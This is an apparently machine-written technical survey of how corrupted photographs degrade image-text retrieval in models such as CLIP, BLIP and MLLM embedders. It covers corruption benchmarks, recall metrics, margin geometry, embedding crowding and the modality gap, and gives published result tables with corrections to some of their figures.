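# Image-text retrieval with corrupted images: how multimodal models fail and what it does to retrieval-augmented assistants

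## How images and texts are matched, and how damage is added and scored

Image-text retrieval means searching a stored collection, called the gallery, for the text that belongs to an image or the image that belongs to a text. The image or text used to search is the query. Photo libraries, shopping apps and document archives depend on this kind of search, and so do retrieval-augmented assistants, in which a language model writes an answer from the search results. Current systems compute a vector, called an embedding, for the query and for every item in the gallery. They then rank the items by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the query's.

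The usual benchmarks test image-text retrieval with clean photographs. In practice, photographs are often blurred, dark, badly cropped or heavily compressed, and scanned documents have other faults. Researchers call this accidental damage "corruption" and call its strength "severity". In an adversarial attack, by contrast, a person deliberately alters the pixels to fool a particular model.

Suppose a collection has three captioned photographs: a dog running on a beach, a dog asleep on a sofa, and a red bus. To search it, the system fills a table with the cosine similarity of each photograph with each caption. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The example's numbers are invented.

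| | "A dog runs along a beach" | "A dog sleeps on a sofa" | "A red bus waits at a stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photo | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Sofa photo | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Bus photo | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Image-to-text search returns the caption with the highest number in a photograph's row, and text-to-image search returns the photograph with the highest number in a caption's column. In this table the highest number in every row and column is on the diagonal, so all six searches succeed.

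If the sofa photo is blurred, its row might fall to 0.20, 0.23 and 0.12. A search that starts from the blurred photo still succeeds, because 0.23 is the highest number in its row. A search that starts from the sofa caption fails, because the beach photo scores 0.24 and the sofa photo only 0.23. The two directions of search need separate scores because the same blur can affect them differently.

### Three kinds of model

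The best-known way to fill such a table is with a dual encoder, which has one network for images and one for texts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a dual encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each network turns its input into a list of features, and a linear projection maps the features into a shared space. CLIP then scales each vector to length one, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector is their cosine similarity.

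Training uses the same kind of table, only much larger. A batch of N pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case) gives N × N similarities, of which the N on the diagonal belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to wrong ones. With s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j, and τ for a learned scaling factor, the loss for row i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

This number is small when the diagonal cell is much higher than the other cells in its row. CLIP's training computes the same quantity for every column and averages the two, which covers both image-to-text and text-to-image search. Radford and colleagues augmented the training images only with a random square crop. They added no blur or noise, though photographs from the web already contain some of both.

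SigLIP, a later dual encoder, is trained with a different loss. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) treated each cell as a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the text belongs to the image, without comparing it with the rest of its row or column. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives the resulting score as the dot product multiplied by a positive scale, plus a bias. The scale and bias are the same for all pairs, so they cannot change the order of the results, and SigLIP ranks by dot product at search time, as CLIP does.

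Dual encoders are fast because neither network needs the other's input. The operator can embed the whole gallery once and store it, so a new query needs only one pass through one encoder and a series of dot products. However, the image encoder has to fit everything in the picture into a single vector before it is compared with any text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Works for Universal Multi-Modal Embeddings?*, list the known weak points of such models: fine spatial detail, relations between objects, long descriptions and high-resolution images.

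A second stage can recover some of that detail. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps a pair of encoders for a first ranking and adds a matching head. The head passes the caption through a text encoder with cross-attention layers, in which each word's representation draws on those of individual image patches. A final linear layer then classifies the pair as matched or unmatched. During training, wrong pairs are sampled more often if the first stage gives them high similarity, since the second stage has to distinguish these from true matches.

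The matching head needs a joint pass for every image-caption pair. The test set of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 5,000 images with five captions each, which makes 125 million pairs. BLIP therefore applies the head only to a shortlist of the best candidates by embedding similarity, 256 on COCO and 128 on Flickr30K, a smaller collection of the same type. If image damage pushes the correct match off the shortlist, the head never scores it and cannot restore its rank. On COCO, the head may move the correct caption back to the top after blur drops it from rank 3 to rank 40, but not after a drop to rank 257.

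The newest kind is the MLLM embedder, an embedding model built from a multimodal large language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, describe one from Alibaba:

1. The input begins with an instruction, by default "Represent the user's input."
2. The item itself follows: a text, an image, a video or any mixture of these.
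3. A special end token closes the input.
4. The network's last hidden state at that token, a vector of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers depending on model size, serves as the embedding.
5. Cosine similarity ranks the gallery, as in CLIP.

Information in this network flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the end token can draw on the whole input. A photograph and a question about it can therefore share one vector, whereas a dual encoder has to score them separately and combine the results by a fixed rule. Alibaba's team also released a companion reranker that serves the same purpose as BLIP's matching head. It processes the query and one candidate together and computes a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

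### Adding the damage

Nearly all tests of retrieval with damaged images borrow from ImageNet-C, a suite designed for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote fifteen small programs that each damage a photograph at five severities, and ran all 75 versions on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

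| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom (a camera moving quickly towards the object) |
| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

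Where possible, the programs vary the damage within a level, so that each image gets different fog, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supplied four extra types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applied the suite to retrieval. It kept the original severity settings and added speckle noise and a "stylize" filter that repaints the image in another style, for a total of 17 types of damage at five levels each, or 85 conditions. From level one to level five, the spread of the Gaussian noise rises from 0.08 to 0.38 on normalised pixel values, and JPEG quality falls from 25 to 7. Pixelation shrinks the image to 60% of its size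 at level one and 25% at level five, then enlarges it again. Even level one can be harsh, since a JPEG quality of 25 out of 100 is far below what a phone camera normally saves.

The same severity level also does different amounts of damage depending on the type of corruption. Qiu and colleagues measured the damage with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. At level five, SSIM is 0.19 for Gaussian noise and 0.36 for zoom blur. They concluded that the loss of quality is of the same order for all types, but the difference is large enough that comparisons between types at "equal severity" deserve some caution.

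Heavy damage might leave an image and its caption no longer matching, in which case a failed search would not show a weakness in the model. Qiu and colleagues had ten volunteers judge 5,000 pairs each, with either the image or the text damaged, and on average the volunteers accepted 99% as still belonging together. This suggests that the damage rarely destroys the match, but judging a single pair is easier than the search task, where the correct caption has to rank above thousands of others, some of them nearly right.

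The suite leaves out some very common faults, including cropping, rotation and watermarks. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for questions about phone photographs, includes these as well as interface overlays, low light and lens distortion. It uses fifteen image operations of its own at three severities.

SnapBench is also the clearest case of a paired design. Only the query changes between the clean and damaged runs, while the intended target, gallery and labels stay the same, so any drop in the score comes from the damage. According to the ImageNet-C paper, all 75 versions in that benchmark come from the same validation images. Chen and colleagues say instead that ImageNet-C uses a new test image for each corruption, and they contrast SnapBench with it on that basis. ImageNet-C has no gallery, because classification does not need one.

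Qiu and colleagues damage the images in their retrieval sets but leave the captions unchanged. In image-to-text search, the query is therefore a damaged image and the gallery contains clean captions. In text-to-image search, the query is a clean caption and the matching photograph must be found in a gallery of damaged images.

### Scoring the search

Every common score starts from one number per query, the rank of the first correct item in the results. Recall at K is the share of queries for which that rank is K or better:

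R@K = (queries with a correct item among the first K results) / (all queries)

Recall on COCO tends to be higher from image to text than from text to image, because each image has five correct captions, any of which counts, while each caption has only one correct image. Li and colleagues reported that BLIP, trained on the smaller of their two training sets, had an R@1 on clean COCO photographs of 80.6% from image to text and 63.1% from text to image.

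Many papers add six recalls into a single number:

RSUM = R@1 + R@5 + R@10 (image to text) + R@1 + R@5 + R@10 (text to image)

With recalls in percent, the maximum is 600. Mean reciprocal rank keeps more of the ranking:

MRR = average over all queries of 1 / (rank of the first correct item)

A correct item in first place contributes 1, in second place 0.5, in tenth place 0.1. MRR is most sensitive near the top, like R@1, but it still gives some credit for a near miss. Finally, the relative drop expresses the damage as a share of the clean score:

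relative drop = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

Qiu and colleagues average this over the corruptions to get the MultiModal Impact score, or MMI. MMI can be calculated from any of the scores above, and the choice of score makes a large difference. For example, a model might have R@1, R@5 and R@10 of 80, 95 and 98 on clean images and 68, 89 and 94 on damaged ones, in both directions. For MRR, this example treats correct items in places two to five as rank 3 and those in places six to ten as rank 8, while the rest add zero.

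| Score | Clean | Damaged | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R@1 | 80 | 68 | 15% |
| MRR | 0.854 | 0.756 | 11% |
| RSUM | 546 | 502 | 8% |
| R@10 | 98 | 94 | 4% |

The same results can be reported as "a loss of 15%" or "a loss of 4%". The loss in RSUM is small because four of its six terms are R@5 and R@10, which are close to 100% on the usual test sets and so change little. (BLIP's R@10 from image to text on Flickr30K is 100%.) When scores are this high, counting failures is more informative. In the example, the share of queries with no correct item in the first ten rises from 2% to 6%, so these failures triple while R@10 falls by only 4%.

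The right score depends on how the results are used. For an app that shows a single answer, R@1 is the relevant score. For an assistant that passes ten results to a language model, R@10 measures how often the correct item is among them, though its position in the list may also matter.

The paired design also shows how many queries changed in each direction. A fall in R@1 from 80 to 68 can mean that 12 queries in 100 went from right to wrong, or that 20 went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The second system is much less stable, even though the average is the same. Averaging over severity levels can also hide sudden failures. Chen and colleagues found that seven of their fifteen image operations did little harm until the strongest level, when performance collapsed.

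Test sets label only some of the valid matches, and Li, Pan and colleagues point out that R@1 counts an unlabelled valid match as an error. This happens even with undamaged images, and pairing does not fully remove the problem. For example, blurring a photo of a dog on a beach may change its top match from its own caption to another that fits equally well. The score then drops, although users would not notice a loss.

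The relative drop needs the most care, because it can make a weak model look good. Suppose model A falls from 80 to 60 and model B from 40 to 34. A has lost 25% and B only 15%, but A still finds the right item nearly twice as often on damaged images. A model that ranks a gallery of 1,000 images at random has an R@1 of 0.1% with or without blur, so its relative drop is zero. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, by their definition, the more robust of two models can have the lower score on damaged data. The relative drop can also make a weak model look worse. If two models each lose ten points, the loss is 12.5% for a model with a clean score of 80 and 25% for one with a clean score of 40.

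Hendrycks and Dietterich ran into this problem with real classifiers, although they measured the rise in errors in percentage points. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, misclassified 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for the older AlexNet, and its errors on damaged images averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. But its rise in errors from clean to damaged images averaged 105% of AlexNet's, so it was slightly less robust by that measure.

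The clean score alone is also misleading. On SnapBench, the dual encoder SigLIP-SO400M had a clean R@1 of 67.0% and the MLLM embedder GME-2B had 61.8%. Under the strongest cropping and downscaling, SigLIP-SO400M fell to 41.7% and GME-2B only to 53.2%. Choosing between the two therefore requires both the clean and the corrupted score of each, even if the relative drop is also reported.

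## How a damaged image changes its embedding and its ranking

Damage to a photograph moves its embedding, which can make a wrong caption rank above the correct one. Simple geometry gives a limit on how far the embedding can move before this happens.

### When the order flips

Let q be the embedding of a query photograph, t the embedding of its correct caption and t' the embedding of a wrong caption, all of length one. The margin is the lead of the correct caption:

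m = q·t − q·t'

Damage moves the query from q to q + d. (Scaling the new vector back to length one multiplies every score by the same positive number, so it does not affect the order.) The new margin is

(q + d)·t − (q + d)·t' = m + d·(t − t')

The captions tie when d·(t − t') equals −m, and the wrong one wins when it is lower still. A dot product cannot be lower than minus the product of the two lengths, so the correct caption is safe as long as

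‖d‖ < m / ‖t − t'‖

where the double bars stand for length.

Suppose the margin is 0.03 and the two captions have a similarity t·t' of 0.82. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.82 = 0.36, so the distance is 0.6 and the safe length is 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05. That corresponds to turning the query by about three degrees.

Many larger movements also leave the ranking unchanged, because only the component of d in the direction from t to t' affects it. In 512 dimensions, a movement of length 0.5 in a random direction, ten times the safe length, would flip this pair only about once in a hundred times. But real damage does not move the embedding in a random direction. Blur removes fine detail from every photograph, so if two captions differ in fine detail, the movement will tend to favour the wrong one.

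At an equal margin, near-identical captions are safer because the formula divides by the distance between them. But their margin can never exceed that distance and is likely to be much smaller, because it depends on how strongly the query's embedding reflects the one detail in which they differ. The correct caption in all the invented cases below is "A red bus waits at a stop".

| Wrong caption | t·t' | ‖t − t'‖ | Margin | Safe length |
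|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog sleeps on a sofa" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| "A red bus drives through a town" | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| "A red bus waits at a crossing", if the embedding clearly reflects the stop | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| The same caption, if the embedding barely reflects the stop | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The safe length for a whole gallery is the smallest safe length for any wrong caption in it. A single near copy like the one in the last row lowers it to 0.01, however different the rest of the gallery is.

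Margins this thin occur in real models. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show a photograph that CLIP correctly labels as a dog when the choices begin "a photo of a" but as a frog when they begin "photograph of the". Such rewording can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. It changes the text embeddings rather than the photograph's, but it eliminates the same margin, the correct label's lead over the others.

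### Crowding and the modality gap

Damage also changes how a whole set of queries lies in the shared space. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Cross-Modal Retrieval with Query Shift*, studied queries that differ from a model's training data, including corrupted photographs. They reported that such queries crowd together and also move away from the gallery. They measured the crowding by the uniformity of the queries, which falls as they bunch up, and the distance from the gallery by the modality gap:

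uniformity = average of ‖zᵢ − z̄_Q‖ over all queries

modality gap = ‖z̄_Q − z̄_G‖

Here zᵢ is the embedding of query i, z̄_Q the average query embedding and z̄_G the average gallery embedding.

The embeddings of clean images and captions have a gap between them too. Chowers and colleagues attribute it to the training loss, which is already close to zero once each image is nearer to its own caption than to any other, even if the images and captions don't overlap. The two encoders start out with separate, tight clusters, and training then aligns images with their captions mostly in directions other than the one that separates the clusters.

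In a follow-up, *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval*, Li, Yang and Peng (2025) reported the same two changes for searches between video and audio and for queries that combine an image with text. They also measured consistency, the average cosine similarity between queries and their correct items, and found that it falls too. Consistency can fall without changing any ranking. For example, if damage lowers an image's similarity to every caption by 0.1, the margins stay the same.

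An independent test on CLIP gives much clearer evidence that corruption crowds image embeddings together than that it widens the gap between image and text embeddings. Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025), in *Uniformity First*, ran a CLIP model on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The task was classification, which works like retrieval from 1,000 short captions such as "a photo of a dog". Their "uniformity loss" is the average of exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) over pairs of images, so it rises when embeddings crowd together. They measured the gap by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the image embeddings would have to move to cover the text embeddings.

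| Images | Accuracy | Uniformity loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.0% | 0.513 | 1.291 |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 0.601 | 1.293 |
| Contrast | 17.9% | 0.744 | 1.337 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 0.855 | 1.299 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 23.1% | 0.715 | 1.311 |

If all pairs of images were equally far apart, a uniformity loss of 0.513 would mean a cosine similarity of 0.67 between any two, and a loss of 0.855 would mean 0.92. So under Gaussian noise, the model gives very different photographs nearly the same embedding. All fifteen corruptions increased this crowding, but crowding does not fully predict accuracy. Elastic stretching crowds the images less than lower contrast does, yet lowers accuracy more.

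The gap hardly changed, even under Gaussian noise, where accuracy collapsed. ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, had a gap of 1.348, larger than that of any corruption, and an accuracy of 74.4%. The comparison is loose because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, but it counts against using the gap as a general measure of damage.

Adachi and colleagues also found that the model's predictions became much less certain. Their entropy rose from 0.75 on clean images, equivalent to an even split between about two classes, to an average of 2.4 on corrupted ones, equivalent to an even split between about eleven. The margins between the leading captions had become much smaller. Naming the damage in the text, as in "a photo of a dog corrupted by fog", lowered average accuracy slightly, to 22.7%.

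One group saw the gap widen and the other did not. Their models and tasks differ, but the disagreement may also come partly from how Li, Hu and colleagues measure the gap. For vectors of length one, the average squared distance from their centre is exactly 1 − ‖centre‖². When queries crowd together, their centre therefore moves towards the surface of the sphere, which can increase its distance from the gallery's centre. For example, suppose both centres have length 0.6 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, which puts them 0.60 apart. If the queries crowd together until their centre has length 0.8, the distance grows to 0.72, although the centre still points in the same direction. Some of the reported widening could therefore be a second measurement of the same crowding.

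### Changing the spread and the gap by hand

Measurements like these show that crowding accompanies failure, which is weaker than showing that it causes failure. Li, Hu and colleagues therefore altered both quantities directly. To change the spread, they moved every query away from the average query or towards it:

z_new = z̄_Q + λ(z − z̄_Q)

A λ above 1 spreads the queries out and a λ below 1 squeezes them together. To change the gap, they moved all queries by the same vector:

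z_new = z − λ(z̄_Q − z̄_G)

In both cases they then scaled the vectors back to length one and searched again. Recall rose when they spread the queries but not when they squeezed them. It fell when the gap was too small or too large, so narrowing the gap did not always help. Li, Yang and Peng repeated both experiments and got the same outcome, but they used the same model and data, so the repetition adds little. More importantly, both papers ran these experiments with BLIP on undamaged COCO photographs, where the shift came from using the model without fine-tuning it on COCO, so the results apply to blur and noise only by analogy.

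Multiplying out the formula for the spread shows why it can affect a ranking at all. The new score of caption t, before rescaling, is

λ z·t − (λ − 1) z̄_Q·t

The term λ z·t alone would rank the captions in the same order as before. The other term is a penalty that depends only on the caption, and for λ above 1 it is largest for captions that resemble the average query. Spreading the queries therefore lowers the rank of captions that score well with almost any query.

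This is useful if damage adds a similar vector to every embedding. Suppose noise turns each query q into 0.5q + 0.5c, where c is a vector that all noisy photographs share. With the margin of 0.03 from before, and similarities of 0.20 between c and the correct caption and 0.24 between c and the wrong one, the new margin is 0.5 × 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.005. The wrong caption now ranks above the correct one, and it will also outrank the correct captions of many other noisy photographs. Subtracting 0.5c leaves 0.5q, which restores the correct order with a margin of 0.015. In a real system, c is unknown and can only be estimated from the average query, which also contains whatever clean photographs have in common.

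The gap formula also changes each caption's score by the same amount for every query, here λ(z̄_Q − z̄_G)·t. If the vector between the two centres is perpendicular to the differences between captions, the amount is also the same for every caption, and no ranking changes. Chowers and colleagues prove that training produces such a perpendicular gap under certain conditions. In real models the gap is only approximately perpendicular, and changing its size had mixed effects in their experiments. Image-to-text retrieval on COCO worked best with the gap unchanged, while some models classified ImageNet photographs better with a slightly larger gap.

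The same paper also gives a reason to want a small gap. Under its assumptions, narrowing the gap leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged but makes the model less likely to change its answer when something disturbs the embeddings. The disturbances tested included reworded text and quantisation (storing the vectors with fewer digits). Whether the benefit extends to damaged photographs remains open, because blur and noise move many embeddings in a common direction, which the theory does not cover.

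Other work also distinguishes the gap from retrieval quality. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) attributes failures of gap reduction in CLIP to hubness, a tendency for a few items to rank first for many different inputs. The caption that ranked first for all the noisy photographs in the example above is such a hub. In *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), recall fell in both directions and the gap widened as the researchers gave more training images the wrong caption, but the paper calls the two "related but not equivalent".

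Li, Hu and colleagues also compared six methods of adapting the same BLIP model, including their own, TCR, again on undamaged COCO photographs. For image queries, versions with higher uniformity always had higher R@1, from 61.7% at a uniformity of 0.82 to 68.9% at 0.93. For text queries this pattern did not hold. The version with the lowest uniformity, 0.74, had an R@1 of 46.6%, while a version with 0.85 had 41.7%. They recommend restoring the gap to its value on the original training data, which they estimated at 0.67, but the best version for image queries had a gap of 0.63, and two versions with 0.68 had lower recall. Crowding is therefore the better supported diagnosis for damaged images, and the evidence for any particular target gap is weak.

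### What pictures of attention can show

Qiu and colleagues illustrated their benchmark with two kinds of picture. The first used optimal transport, which assigns the words of a caption to patches of the image at the lowest total cost. It matched words to the right objects in the clean photograph and after glass blur or brightness changes, but mostly failed after pixelation or zoom blur. The second came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the image regions that most influence an output. They applied it to BLIP's cross-attention, one word at a time. The highlighted regions were reasonable after a brightness change, but wrong for words such as "door" and "glasses" after zoom blur and pixelation.

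For CLIP without fine-tuning, RSUM on Flickr30K was 533.7 on clean photographs and 530.1 under either brightness or glass blur, but it fell to 469.5 under pixelation and 457.8 under zoom blur. Qiu and colleagues see the pictures as confirming this pattern.

The Grad-CAM pictures are better read as illustrations, because a few examples from the mildest and harshest corruptions cannot show how often misplaced attention goes with a failed search. Measuring this would require scoring where each word's highlight falls on thousands of photographs and comparing the successful searches with the failed ones. The pictures also come from the captioning experiments and depict cross-attention between words and patches. CLIP is a dual encoder and has no cross-attention, so the pictures do not depict how it computes its ranking. A misplaced highlight also cannot show whether the glasses are still recognisable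 in the blurred photograph.

Similar caution applies to the maps in the query-shift papers, where the queries look more scattered and closer to the gallery after adaptation. The maps are made with t-SNE, which reduces vectors to two dimensions. It is designed to keep neighbours together but distorts larger distances, and uniformity and the modality gap both depend on those distances.

### Badly encoded or destroyed

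A damaged photograph can lead to the wrong caption for two reasons. The picture may still contain the evidence for the right caption, but the encoder produces a poor embedding. Or the damage may have removed the evidence, so no encoder could recover it.

Adachi and colleagues use a result from information theory to connect destruction with crowding. Let X be the clean image, X' the damaged one and Z its embedding. The encoder sees only X', so the embedding cannot contain more information about the clean image than the damaged image does:

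I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; X')

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. As the damage worsens, the right-hand side shrinks. They argue that if the encoder's own randomness stays about the same, the embeddings are likely to become less varied, meaning more crowded. They conclude that methods that only adjust finished embeddings cannot recover what is missing, and that the encoder itself has to change.

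The inequality is correct, but it sets only an upper limit, and an encoder can fall far below it. Crowding alone does not prove that information is lost. If every query moves nine tenths of the way towards the centre, the queries look almost identical, but multiplying the remaining differences between them by ten restores the original differences.

Li, Hu and colleagues' results on corrupted COCO photographs suggest that some of the loss is of this recoverable kind. With BLIP and the strongest corruptions, average R@1 from image to text was 45.0%. Spreading the queries with λ = 2 and adjusting the gap raised it to 52.7% without changing the model. These adjustments use averages over batches of queries and contain no information about which caption belongs to which photograph, so the extra correct answers must have come from evidence already in the damaged embeddings. This contradicts the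 strict version of Adachi and colleagues' conclusion, at least for retrieval with BLIP.

Adapting the encoder with TCR raised the average further, to 59.1%, which suggests that the pictures also contained evidence that the original embeddings had missed or hidden. Under zoom blur, R@1 rose from 8.4% to 18.7% after the adjustments and to 32.2% after adaptation. The remaining failures could be due to either cause. Even if a method recovers nothing, the evidence may still be there, because another encoder might find it.

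True destruction of information is easiest to recognise when it makes different photographs identical. If a crop removes the only object that distinguishes two photographs and the remaining pixels are the same, every encoder gives them the same embedding and every search returns the same results for both. If each photograph has its own single correct caption, at most one of the two searches can rank the right caption first, so R@1 on this pair cannot exceed 50%. For n identical photographs, the limit is 1/n.

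Whether enough evidence survives also depends on the gallery. A heavily pixelated photograph may still clearly show a bus, which is enough if the other captions are about dogs and sofas. But if the gallery includes captions for the number 12 bus and the number 72 bus, and pixelation has merged the digits into a grey patch, the photograph no longer shows which caption is correct. Qiu and colleagues did not ask their volunteers to make this kind of choice. A direct test would show people the damaged photograph with the correct caption and its closest competitor, and ask them to choose. If they choose correctly, the photograph still contains the evidence and the encoder is at fault.

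## Caption retrieval with CLIP, BLIP and models of their generation

*Are Multimodal Models Robust to Image and Text Perturbations?* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version of the benchmark described above. It covered nine models, five of them for retrieval: CLIP, BLIP, ViLT, ALBEF and TCL. Qiu and colleagues added three models in the 2024 journal version but tested them only on captioning. All five retrieval models predate the MLLM embedders, so their scores now serve as a historical baseline.

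ViLT processes image patches and words together in a single network, so it has to run once for every image-caption pair. ALBEF, like BLIP, has an image encoder, a text encoder and a further network that combines their outputs. TCL adds to ALBEF a training loss that compares images with images and texts with texts. Some models ran "zero-shot", without training on the benchmark's photographs, and others ran "fine-tuned", after further training on them. CLIP and TCL ran both ways, which makes seven versions in all.

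The Flickr30K test set has 1,000 photographs with five captions each, a fifth the size of COCO's. Qiu and colleagues tested each model's published weights on both sets under all 85 combinations of corruption and severity, and averaged the RSUM.

| Model | Flickr30K clean | Flickr30K damaged | Drop | COCO clean | COCO damaged | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 533.7 | 499.2 | 6.5% | 394.5 | 350.3 | 11.2% |
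| CLIP, fine-tuned | 544.3 | 499.3 | 8.3% | 420.5 | 358.5 | 14.7% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 577.7 | 527.3 | 8.7% | 504.6 | 438.3 | 13.1% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 580.9 | 527.2 | 9.2% | 516.6 | 458.7 | 11.2% |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 573.4 | 516.2 | 10.0% | 497.2 | 430.9 | 13.3% |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 522.0 | 408.7 | 21.7% | 441.5 | 356.5 | 19.3% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 563.8 | 427.4 | 24.2% | 477.2 | 371.8 | 22.1% |

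These figures contain a few small errors. BLIP's 17 scores on COCO average 457.3, not 458.7, which makes its drop 11.5% and puts zero-shot CLIP slightly ahead of it. For fine-tuned CLIP on Flickr30K, the summary table and the detailed recall tables give different scores for snow (464 and 503) and frost (503 and 533). With the higher values, its drop would be 7.5%. The order of the models on Flickr30K is the same either way.

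On COCO, zero-shot CLIP has the smallest percentage drop of the seven models but also the lowest score on damaged photographs, so a small drop does not make a model the best choice for them. Even ViLT, which loses 19.3%, scores slightly higher than CLIP on the damaged photographs, and BLIP scores more than 100 points higher. CLIP also loses the fewest points, 34.5 on Flickr30K and 44.2 on COCO, compared with 53.7 and 59.3 for BLIP, so its small percentage drop is not just an effect of dividing by the clean score.

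Five of the seven versions lose a larger share of their RSUM on COCO than on Flickr30K. The geometry of margins would predict this, because COCO's gallery is five times as large and so more likely to contain a close competitor for the correct item. The RSUM on Flickr30K is also closer to its maximum, which hides some of the damage. The two exceptions, ViLT and zero-shot TCL, have the largest drops on both sets.

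### The worst and the mildest damage

Qiu and colleagues describe zoom blur as the most harmful corruption for most models. At the strongest level, it blends the photograph with copies of itself enlarged by up to a third, so objects near the edges smear outwards. It is the worst of the 17 for six of the seven versions on COCO but for only three on Flickr30K: ViLT, ALBEF and BLIP. The relative drops in RSUM on Flickr30K were:

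| Model | Brightness | Stylization | Pixelation | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 0.7% | **16.1%** | 12.0% | 14.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.1% | **19.7%** | 16.6% | 18.4% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 1.0% | 19.7% | 24.5% | **28.0%** |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 1.1% | 17.0% | 15.5% | **27.5%** |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 0.9% | 21.7% | **35.1%** | 30.7% |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 4.8% | 25.8% | 46.9% | **54.7%** |
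| TCL, zero-shot | 9.7% | 39.1% | **56.2%** | 55.4% |

Stylization is worse than zoom blur for both zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP, and pixelation is worse than zoom blur for both versions of TCL. On COCO, the only exception is fine-tuned CLIP, whose RSUM is lower under snow (289.3) than under zoom blur (291.0). Many of these differences are small, but zoom blur lowers CLIP's scores much less than the other models' scores. Zero-shot CLIP also has the highest RSUM of all seven under zoom blur on both sets, with 457.8 against BLIP's 421.1 on Flickr30K and 294.6 against 291.6 on COCO.

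The mildest corruption is always brightness or glass blur. The glass blur result is surprising because glass blur changes the pixels about as much as zoom blur does. At the strongest level, the structural similarity to the original is 0.32 for glass blur and 0.36 for zoom blur. Glass blur also harms image classifiers. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 of them on similar corruptions, and each one's accuracy under glass blur was within nine percentage points of its accuracy under zoom blur.

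Image size is a possible explanation. Glass blur shuffles pixels over a fixed distance of a few pixels, while zoom blur and pixelation scale with the image. COCO photographs are typically about 640 pixels wide, and models shrink them before encoding. If the images were corrupted before they were shrunk, shrinking would have averaged out much of the glass blur but left the zoom blur. In that case, glass blur at severity five would be milder still on a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide. Anyone who applies these corruption programs to other photographs should therefore check the image size before comparing results with this benchmark.

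### The first result in each direction

RSUM gives little indication of how often the top result is right. The detailed tables give R@1 for each direction, but only for damaged inputs. The same study also damaged captions. Among its mildest edits, stray punctuation changes the RSUM of BLIP, ALBEF and TCL on COCO by less than one point, and rewriting captions in the active voice changes CLIP's by one point. Because these changes are small, R@1 under these edits can serve as an estimate of the clean value. The table gives R@1 on COCO in percent, with image-to-text search before the slash and text-to-image search after it.

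| Model | Nearly clean | Average of 17 corruptions | Pixelation | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 81.8 / 63.9 | 66.9 / 53.8 | 56.1 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 31.8 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 77.6 / 60.7 | 61.8 / 49.5 | 45.9 / 36.3 | 29.4 / 29.2 |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 75.6 / 59.0 | 60.0 / 48.3 | 37.7 / 32.0 | 24.5 / 27.2 |
| TCL, zero-shot | 71.4 / 53.5 | 50.3 / 37.0 | 21.2 / 17.4 | 16.7 / 15.3 |
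| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.5 / 36.1 | 45.9 / 32.4 | 36.3 / 27.9 | 32.4 / 26.9 |

BLIP's R@1 falls by 18% in image-to-text retrieval and by 16% in text-to-image retrieval, while its RSUM falls by only 11%. An app that shows a single result is therefore affected considerably more than the drop in RSUM would indicate. CLIP's R@1 falls by about a fifth in image-to-text retrieval and by a little over a tenth in text-to-image retrieval.

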